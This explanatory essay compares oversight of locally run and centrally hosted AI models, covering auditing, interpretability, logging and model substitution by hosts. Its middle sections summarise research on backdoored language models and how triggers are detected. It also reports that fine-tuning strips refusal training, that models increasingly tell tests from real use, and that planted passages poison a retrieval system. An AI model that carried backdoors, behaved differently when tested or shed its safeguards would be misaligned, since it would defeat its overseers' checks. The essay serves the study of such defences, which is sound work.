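# Does running AI locally make oversight and accountability easier than running it centrally?

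## What do local, edge and centralised deployment mean, and who controls what in each?

In centralised deployment, an artificial intelligence model runs on the servers of a provider, the company that develops the model or hosts it for others, and people send it requests over a network. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app work this way. In local deployment, the model runs on hardware that its user or the user's organisation controls, such as a laptop, an office workstation or a hospital's own servers (businesses call this "on-premises"). Whoever runs a model this way is its owner, even if another company holds the copyright. In edge deployment, the model runs on the device where people use its output, such as a phone, a car, a camera or a drone. The device's user may control its software, but often the manufacturer does.

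Some people argue that a model is easier to supervise on its owner's machine, because the owner can inspect it, record what it does and alter it. Others argue that a provider running a model centrally can monitor it more reliably, and can correct or retire it for everyone at once.

### Weights, fine-tuning and open-weight release

A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. To run a finished language model, software turns the user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a token (a short word or part of one). It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next. The weights stay fixed throughout, so anyone with a copy of them, suitable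 software and enough memory can run the model with no connection to the company that trained it.

Anyone with a copy can also change the model. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which alters its weights. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Local AI Governance*, a review of the policy problems that local models raise, that a user can do this on a local machine or on fairly cheap rented servers, using free software with a graphical interface. Someone with a copy can also change the model's behaviour without altering the weights, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each request.

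Most companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights secret, but others publish them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model "open weights" if anyone may download and run it, and reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight models. Only a few projects, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, count as open source in Lambert's sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none provides the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore usually inspect all its weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

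### What runs on a laptop or phone, and how far behind it is

Memory is the main limit on which models an ordinary computer can run. A model with 12 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, needs 24 gigabytes for the weights alone. Sokhansanj describes several ways developers get around this. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, sometimes as few as three. At four bits, the same model's weights take up 6 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A "mixture of experts" design uses only a fraction of the weights for each token, which speeds up the calculation and lets part of the model sit in cheaper memory. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, which gives the small models some of the large ones' ability.

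By late 2026 these methods had made it possible to run useful models on consumer hardware. In June, Google introduced Gemma 4 12B for laptops, having already released a smaller version for phones (Torres, 2026, *Google's New Gemma 4 12B AI Model Is Built for Laptops*). In October, LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) ranked 116 open-weight models for Apple computers. The top-ranked model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, needs 24 gigabytes of memory and produces 118 tokens a second on a high-end Apple chip. In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) recommends that related model for programming on a MacBook, although it made his laptop very hot, and calls it the first local model that made sense to him as a general intelligence.

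However, a fast local model is not necessarily useful. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that a model with 26 billion weights generates about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming graphics cards. In the first independent test on real programming work, the same model read the code but made no edits.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail the best hosted models. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,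 scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Other measures give similar results. Mozilla compared how long a task each kind of model can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026, while the research group Epoch AI put it at four. These figures all depend on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects its own period. Raschka notes that developers may also have stronger models they have not released.

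These figures describe the best open-weight models, which do not fit on a laptop. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they would fill about 550 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory that LLMCheck's top-ranked model needs. A hospital or bank with its own servers can run a model about three months behind the best hosted one, but the gap is larger for somebody using a laptop or phone.

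### Where a model runs and who controls it

Where a model runs does not determine who controls it. A company that installs an open-weight model on rented cloud servers decides which version to use and what to record, even though the cloud provider houses the servers. A phone owner may have no way to alter a model that runs on their own phone.

Control over a model includes six powers: seeing how people use it, keeping logs of that use, inspecting the weights, changing the model, patching it (correcting a fault after release) and withdrawing it from use. The table below lists who normally holds each power in five common arrangements, though contracts and settings can change this.

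| Arrangement | See use | Keep logs | Inspect weights | Change the model | Patch it | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Provider; each customer sees only its own requests | Provider; customers can record their own requests and answers | Provider | Provider; some let customers fine-tune a version | Provider, for all users at once | Provider |
| Vendor-managed model on a phone or PC | Device owner; also the vendor, if the software reports back | Vendor decides what the software records and sends | Vendor; the owner only by getting past any protection | Vendor | Vendor, through software updates | Vendor can block the feature; the owner can often delete the model |
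| Open weights on the owner's machine | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner; the developer can only publish a new version | Owner, for that copy; nobody can recall all copies |
| Open weights on rented cloud servers | Customer; the cloud company sees the account and the computing use | Customer; the cloud company keeps its own account records | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer; the cloud company can close the account, which stops that copy |
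| Provider's closed model in a customer's air-gapped network | Customer | Customer | Provider | Provider, by delivering a new version | Provider prepares the patch and the customer installs it | Customer can switch it off; the provider depends on the contract |

People who praise local AI usually have in mind open weights on the owner's machine, which is roughly what Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has set up at home. One party then holds all six powers over that copy. If the party rents servers instead, it keeps most of those powers, but the company that owns the servers also has some control. Sokhansanj argues that open models are easier to regulate in data centres because running them there generally requires a large investment and a physical presence, while a model on a personal computer has neither.

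An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. Governments use them for classified work, and Anthropic's Claude models run in some of them. The provider keeps the weights secret but cannot see what the customer does with the model, so neither party holds all six powers.

Vendor-managed models vary more than the others. Some vendors receive nothing from the device during use, and some receive every request.

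### Microsoft Paint: a local model that its owner does not control

Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, can generate pictures from a written description. On Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's name for Windows computers with a chip for AI calculations, the Cocreator feature makes the picture on the computer itself. Microsoft still requires the user to be online and signed in with a Microsoft account.

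In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, the software engineer Xusheng Li (2026) took Paint apart to see how it handles a request for an image. Paint first sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server, which checks it against Microsoft's content rules. The server returns a revised prompt and, according to CyberInsider's account of Li's findings, two identifying numbers. The PC's own chip then generates the picture, and Paint hides one of the two numbers in the pixels as an invisible watermark. The watermark consists of the 16-byte number, a marker byte and a check byte, and Paint scatters at least three copies of each of its 144 bits across the image. If the watermarking fails, Paint shows an error and withholds the picture. Users can turn off the visible Copilot logo, but that setting has no effect on the hidden number.

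After generating an image, Paint reportedly contacts Microsoft again and uploads the image so that Microsoft can sign its Content Credentials, a record attached to the file of how it was made. This account appears in Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) and in *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, an essay comparing how vendors control on-device AI. Both draw on Li's work, so they are not independent sources. Microsoft states that it does not store the images that users supply or generate, which would be consistent with an upload if Microsoft deletes the image after signing.

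Reports differ on whether the hidden number identifies a person. Office Watch calls it a tag for each image and each user, while CyberInsider says it appears to belong to a single act of generation, not to a person or a device. CyberInsider's reading fits the evidence better, since Li observed what the program and the server exchange but did not have access to Microsoft's databases. Still, Microsoft acknowledges that it collects user and device identifiers together with prompts, so it could probably match a number to an account if it keeps both the numbers and the identifiers. The EU's AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* notes, but it does not require a separate number for every prompt.

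Microsoft therefore has some control over a model that runs on someone else's computer. It sees each prompt, can refuse it, and can suspend people who repeatedly break its rules, permanently in severe cases. The PC's owner has some control too. Microsoft says the image generation model that Windows offers to other apps stays on the device until the user removes it in the settings. A skilled owner can do more. Li found four encrypted model files in Paint's program folder, located the keys in another of the program's files, and decrypted all four.

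Two comparisons help to separate the effect of location from the effect of control. Paint also has a feature called Image Creator, which generates pictures on remote servers. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* describes the filtering and the collection of prompts and identifiers in almost the same words that the company uses for the on-device features. Running the model on the PC seems to have changed little about what Microsoft can see of a user's requests. A user can also install Stable Diffusion, the family of image models that Paint runs locally, on the same PC without Paint, and then holds the powers that Microsoft has in Paint. Office Watch reports that such an installation makes no moderation call and adds no watermark.

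A vendor can set the rules of an on-device model in advance without receiving the user's requests. Apple, unlike Microsoft, appears to do this. Its photo editing marks AI-edited pictures with an invisible watermark that users cannot turn off, and *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* finds no public sign that Apple's software contacts a server for each image.

### Oversight and accountability

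Oversight means being able to see what a system does and to step in, before or while it acts. Testing a model before release is part of oversight, but it has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That makes it more important that somebody can watch a model in use.

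Accountability means that an identifiable party has to explain what happened, using evidence that others can check, and bear consequences. It applies after the event and depends more on records and a responsible party than on direct control of the system.

Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose a man uses a model on his own laptop to write false reviews of a rival's restaurant. He has full oversight of the model, because he reads every draft and can stop it at any moment. But if he posts the reviews under invented names and deletes the files, the rival may never find out who was responsible, and no one is held accountable. Now suppose a company sends a survey drone beyond radio contact for an hour. No one has oversight of its model during that time, because no one can see what it is doing or interrupt it. The company is still accountable, because the drone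 carries a registration number and a flight recorder. If it crashes into a greenhouse, investigators can read the recorder, and the company has to explain the crash and pay for the damage.

It also matters who is overseeing whom. Arguments about local and central AI tend to mix up three relations:

- **Owner over model.** The person or organisation running a model checks what it does and corrects it. Customers of a hosted service have a weaker version of this relation, since they can check the answers but not the model.
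- **Provider over user.** A company watches how people use its model and can warn them, refuse requests or close accounts.
- **Outsiders over both.** Regulators, courts, independent researchers and injured people try to find out what a provider or an owner did, and to make them answer for it.

All three appear in the Paint case. The PC's owner has little oversight of the model, while Microsoft has a good deal of oversight of the user. Li, an outsider, could examine the part of the process that ran on the PC but not Microsoft's records of it. The legal categories are a little different. The EU AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a "deployer", which includes both a hospital with its own servers and one that pays for a hosted service.

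### The two arguments

The case for local deployment starts from the owner's relation to the model. Sokhansanj lists privacy, the freedom to customise a model and independence from large companies among the benefits of running AI locally, and the argument about oversight builds on the same facts:

1. An owner who holds the weights can examine the model itself. A provider's customer can examine only its answers.
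2. The owner can record every request and every answer, and can keep the records for as long as they may be useful.
3. The owner can change the model, keep it at a version that has passed its tests, or switch it off. No company can alter it from a distance.
4. The owner is usually the first to suffer from the model's mistakes, and so has a strong reason to watch it.
5. Local deployment therefore gives one identifiable party the means to look, the means to step in and a reason to do both, which makes oversight and accountability easier.

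The case for centralised deployment starts from the provider's relation to its users, and from what outsiders can reach. Sokhansanj supplies material for this side as well, observing that a central platform can log every prompt and response, whereas nobody can monitor a local model from outside without breaking into the owner's system:

1. A provider handles the requests of all its users in one place. It can scan them with classifiers, smaller models that look for signs of misuse, and can notice patterns that no single owner would see.
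2. When a fault appears, the provider can correct the model for everyone or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.
3. Some owners are the ones who need watching. An owner can remove a model's safeguards, keep no logs and run it where no one else can see.
4. Regulators and courts can find and question a few large companies more easily than a great many scattered owners.
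5. Centralised deployment therefore puts the means to watch, correct and withdraw a model with a party that outsiders can hold to account, which makes oversight and accountability easier.

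## What can the owner of a local model inspect and change, and what does that reveal?

An owner who holds the weights can examine the model itself, as the case for local deployment assumes. But the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so the owner may not learn much by looking at them.

### Black-box and white-box access

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send questions and read the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access and argue, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that it is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with white-box access can also read the weights and the activations (the numbers a model calculates while producing an answer) and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access lies between the two, as when a service reports how probable each token was. Outside-the-box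 access means information about how the developer built the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An ordinary customer of a hosted service has black-box access, though some providers also report token probabilities or let customers fine-tune a version of the model.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. Casper and colleagues add that a customer cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

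A model's activations can provide evidence that its answers cannot. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users' political views. The auditor can question the model, but this only produces examples in which it seems to flatter users or doesn't. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adapting to them. If it succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model flatters users, because a model may represent information without using it.

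An owner can also test a model more efficiently and without a provider's usage limits. Someone with the weights can calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for prompts that make the model fail. This has helped people test closed models too, since several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such searches on open models.

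An auditor can fine-tune a model to reveal abilities that it has but does not normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can almost entirely undo that training. The auditor then learns what the model could do for someone else who removed its safeguards.

Finally, an owner can freeze a version and rerun an old input, although an exact repeat requires more than the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe two reasons why the same model can answer the same question differently. The first is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks a token at random according to

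P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. When T is close to zero, the token with the highest score almost always wins. The second reason is a side effect of running a busy service. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly alter the scores, as does a change of chip. An owner can set the temperature to zero, run the request alone, and keep the same software and hardware. A customer can at most choose the temperature.

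The owner of a local model can run black-box tests as well as tests that require the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box tests work on any kind of model and capture how the system behaves in practice.

### Readable numbers and understood models

The usual objection is that an owner can read every number in a model and still not understand it. Interpretability research works on this problem, and much of it concerns neurons, the small units inside a model that each combine many inputs into one activation. Early work was discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small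 language model, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14 for how well people could interpret it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. The famous neuron apparently responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the earlier results. The essay also reports preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

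In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the Gospel writer. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

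The larger conclusion is disputed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A person could know what nearly every part of a model represents and still be unable to predict what the model will do.

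The connections between neurons remain particularly hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that two parts of a model can have a strong connection in the weights even though they are never active together on real text. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism.

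The owner would also have many activations to examine. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in use in each layer of one Qwen model and switched off the rest, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But at 320 neurons per token, a 500-token letter would leave 160,000 activations to examine in every layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

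So an owner with the right skills can often find out which concepts a model is using, and this has become easier since 2023. But nobody can yet tell from the weights why a large model reached a particular decision. The findings also apply most directly to models that people can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether the techniques work on the big laboratories' unpublished designs, though at least some probably do.

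### Hidden behaviour and missing training data

White-box access matters most when somebody has deliberately hidden something in a model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a phrase or topic, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Ordinary tests miss this unless they happen to include the trigger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and that anyone involved could add a backdoor.

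Several 2026 methods search for backdoors, and their results depend heavily on the kind of trigger. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, lets a suspect model generate text freely, which should lead it to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples it memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, about half as many as the Qwen models that people now run on good laptops.

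The scanner's assumption holds less well when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger involved obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 pieces of text from it, and only one was related to the hidden behaviour.

Other methods look at the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the exact trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Both models were very small by current standards, and the method failed against some models trained to defeat it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports a weaker result for a different detector, which scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and needed examples of backdoored models to compare with.

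An owner can also watch the activations while the model is running to try to catch the trigger when it appears. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods tested detected a simple trigger well once the model had learned it thoroughly. With a trigger that depended on context, two common methods did little better than chance, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect. Detecting a trigger does not necessarily give the owner a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German on a secret cue. The cue could be detected from internal features almost every time, but some of those features did not control the switch.

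*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. An owner who downloads both versions can make the same comparison. A customer of a hosted service cannot run scans that need weights or activations, and has to rely on the provider to run them.

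These methods give owners a reasonable chance of finding a crude backdoor in a fairly small model, but none of them can certify that a model has no backdoor.

Weights also contain no usable record of where a behaviour came from. Auditors who have the training data can look for poisoned examples, copyrighted works and groups of people whom the data leaves out. Auditors of widely used datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that the datasets' creators had overlooked. Most owners of open-weight models do not have the data, so they cannot make these checks. Remiddi (2026), who runs large models at home for privacy and control, likewise writes in *Local AI Is Not Enough* that a model on one's own machine "is not automatically transparent".

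### Hosted models that change or differ without notice

The argument for freezing a local copy depends largely on hosted models changing over time. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence that they might. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version responded less to instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The two versions of GPT-4 were openly different, so the study measured how much an update can change a model's behavior and didn't uncover a secret change.

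Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether companies that host open-weight models serve the model they advertise. Their test takes a set of prompts and collects several answers to each, some from the hosted service and some from a reference copy of the published weights. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and then calculates:

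distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The researchers simulated how large the distance could get by chance, and failed a service only if it exceeded that. In trials on models they had altered, with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

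They then tested 31 services for four Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and one of them was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can also cause a failure, so failing does not prove dishonesty or even poor quality. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed, as the paper discloses.) Auditing a service cost at most a dollar per set of prompts.

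This test needs a reference copy, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. For a closed model, a customer can at best compare the service with its own past behaviour. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues did this by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the reply's first token. They flagged a change only when the probabilities shifted far outside their usual variation. In experiments on models they controlled, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

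The researchers found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 a year for each service. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, including several changes to the same DeepSeek model at one host. They detected none in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. When they asked about some of the changes, two companies did not reply and two said they could not share details. The method cannot distinguish an altered model from new hardware. It also works only where a service reports probabilities, which 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did.

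A newer method avoids that restriction. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model shifts the odds between them, so anyone can detect the change from which token comes out. They tried this on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that also used only the text of the answers.

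The same paper describes two failures of developers' own services. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at worst they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Grok, the model on the social network X, ran with altered system prompts on three occasions that year. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees and a bad update.

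The most serious discrepancies come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 "shadow" services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often for people in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Eleven of the 24 models tested from three of the services failed an identity check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The identity checks are statistical, so they suggest that models were substituted but don't prove who substituted which model.

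A reseller can make model substitution harder to detect by doing it for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, explains that honest hosts also use undisclosed settings that alter their output, so an auditor has to allow for many legitimate variations. Its test flags individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model, and within single providers.

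Together, these studies are stronger evidence against companies that host or resell other people's models than against developers serving their own. A customer who rents Llama or DeepSeek through a hosted service loses much of the stability that open weights make possible, and can regain it by running the same weights on their own machine.

### Explaining a decision made eight months ago

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters for its skin clinic, and in April 2026 the model marks a letter about one patient's lesion as routine. In December the patient learns that the lesion was a melanoma and asks why the letter wasn't marked urgent. The hospital has kept the letter, the model's instructions and its answer.

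If the hospital ran a local model and archived it, the staff can rerun the letter on the same version. They first compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to check that the archived file matches the one in use in April. If the model labels the letter "routine" again, they can change one detail at a time. They might find that the label changes to "urgent" when the sentence about bleeding moves to the top, and that the patient's age and sex make no difference. That would give the patient a specific explanation, and the hospital could look for other letters that mention bleeding only near the end. An independent expert could repeat the experiment on a copy of the model.

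Such experiments show what would have changed the answer, but not everything that produced it. Asking the model for its reasons would not help much because, as Casper and colleagues noted in 2024, language models' explanations tend not to match how they arrived at an answer. The archive also has to include the exact quantised file, the system prompt, the settings and any documents the software added to the request. A hospital that recorded only the model's name could easily download a slightly different version and get a different result.

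Now suppose the hospital had used a hosted model that the provider retired in September. The staff still have the letter and the answer, but they cannot run the experiment. They could send the letter to the newer model, but an answer of "urgent" would not show why the old model's answer was "routine". They also cannot rule out a temporary fault on the provider's servers that day, like the one that affected Claude in 2025. If the provider has kept the old weights, it could run the tests for the hospital, but the hospital and the patient would have to trust the provider about which model it used and how that model behaved.

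### Pinned versions and deeper access for auditors

Many providers reduce this disadvantage by offering pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same until the provider retires them. The tracking data suggest that some providers keep this promise. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in one dated version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025. A pinned version with a long guaranteed life might be enough for a hospital that needs to explain its decisions for a year or two, but the guarantee has to last as long as patients can bring complaints. Customers also have no practical way to verify that the version has stayed the same, other than running such tests themselves or obtaining technical proof of what the server runs.

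Providers can also give auditors white-box access without letting the weights leave their servers. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper describes an interface through which auditors could run almost any analysis remotely but could not copy the model. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock version of the model and have the provider run them on the real one, or work in a secure room on the provider's premises. One precedent for on-site inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

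An auditor admitted on these terms could learn more than almost any owner of an open-weight model, because the provider can also supply the training data and the results of its internal tests. But the provider decides whom to admit and what to show them. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it, and an interface open to a few chosen auditors doesn't help a hospital that wants to investigate one letter. The owner of a local model can begin that investigation the same afternoon if someone on staff knows how.

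## Do the people who run local models keep watch over them?

The hospital in the melanoma example can investigate only because someone archived the model and kept the records months before the patient complained. Holding the weights makes this possible, but the owner decides whether to do it, apart from some legal duties to keep logs.

### What a useful log contains

A chat history contains questions and answers, which is too little to explain a decision. The skin clinic would need six kinds of entry for each referral letter:

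| Entry | What the clinic would record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checksum of the model file, software version and settings | Whether a later rerun uses the same model |
| Input | The letter and the system prompt | What the model had to work from |
| Sources retrieved | Any passages from the clinic's guidelines that the software added to the request | Whether an outdated or false document misled the model |
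| Tool calls | Each request the model made to another program, such as the booking system | What the model did, as well as what it wrote |
| Output | The label "routine" and any text with it | What the staff saw |
| Human approval | Who accepted or changed the label, and when | Whether a person checked the decision |

The log should also show where it is incomplete. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a record for companies that manage many devices, with a field that marks whether an event was observed, missing or never collected. Without such a field, a reviewer can't tell whether an empty log means that nothing happened or that the logging failed.

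Their record leaves out raw messages and screenshots because a log itself stores private information. That suits a search for security problems, but the clinic could not rerun a letter it had not kept. An owner who wants to explain decisions has to keep sensitive material and protect it. The owner can also edit the log afterwards without being detected, unless something makes the changes visible.

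### Logging on a Raspberry Pi

Keeping such records does not take expensive hardware. In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer (*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, 2026). They disconnected the software from the network and gave it 950 passages from Wikipedia. For each question, the software found the passages most similar to it and added them to the prompt. One of three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion weights, then had to answer from those passages and cite one, or reply that it could not answer.

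The researchers asked 300 questions. One hundred could be answered from the passages, and another hundred were about the same topics but could not. The rest concerned articles the researchers had left out. With three passages per question, the two larger models each correctly answered 75 of the 100 answerable questions, and the smallest answered 27. The largest model was much more concise, but its median time per question was 50 seconds, compared with 22 for the middle one.

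All three models declined at least 91% of the questions about missing articles. They declined fewer questions when the topic was familiar but did not contain the answer, with the largest model declining 71% and the smallest 47%. Some automatic checks helped. The smallest model often produced a citation without an answer, and a rule that treated these responses as refusals cut the error rate among its answered questions from 81% to 46%.

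The prototype logged the retrieval scores, the answers, automated scores for whether the passages supported each answer, and whether the document collection had passed its security checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue that such records can show what information the system had at a given time and why it answered or declined. They conclude that running a model locally makes it practical to collect evidence that is hard to get from a cloud service.

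Their own attack on the system shows the limits of such evidence. They chose 30 questions that the middle model had answered correctly, wrote 150 passages containing false answers, and installed them as a properly signed update. The model then got none of the 30 right. It gave the planted answer 14 times, and 13 of those answers passed every automatic check. A log of retrieved passages would let an investigator trace the false answers to the update, but only after someone had noticed that they were false.

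The study supports the claim that a local owner can collect good evidence with little overhead, but it does not support the comparison with the cloud because the researchers did not test a hosted system. A company that searches its own documents and sends the results to a hosted model can log the passages, scores and answers just as well, though it cannot record for itself exactly which model produced the answer. The prototype also took no actions and had no human reviewer, so the study did not test whether tool calls or approvals could be logged. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, though they published their code and the result for every question.

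### Vitalik Buterin's setup

Buterin (2026) describes his careful setup in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, a post on his website. He runs a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on a laptop. The model works as an agent, meaning it can use other programs to carry out tasks, and it has access to his email and Signal messages.

Buterin does most of this work inside a sandbox, which limits a program to the files and connections he allows. If he starts the agent in one folder, it cannot read the rest of the disk. He also wrote a small program that controls the agent's access to his messages. The agent can read them and can send messages to him, but a message to anyone else waits until he approves it in a separate window.

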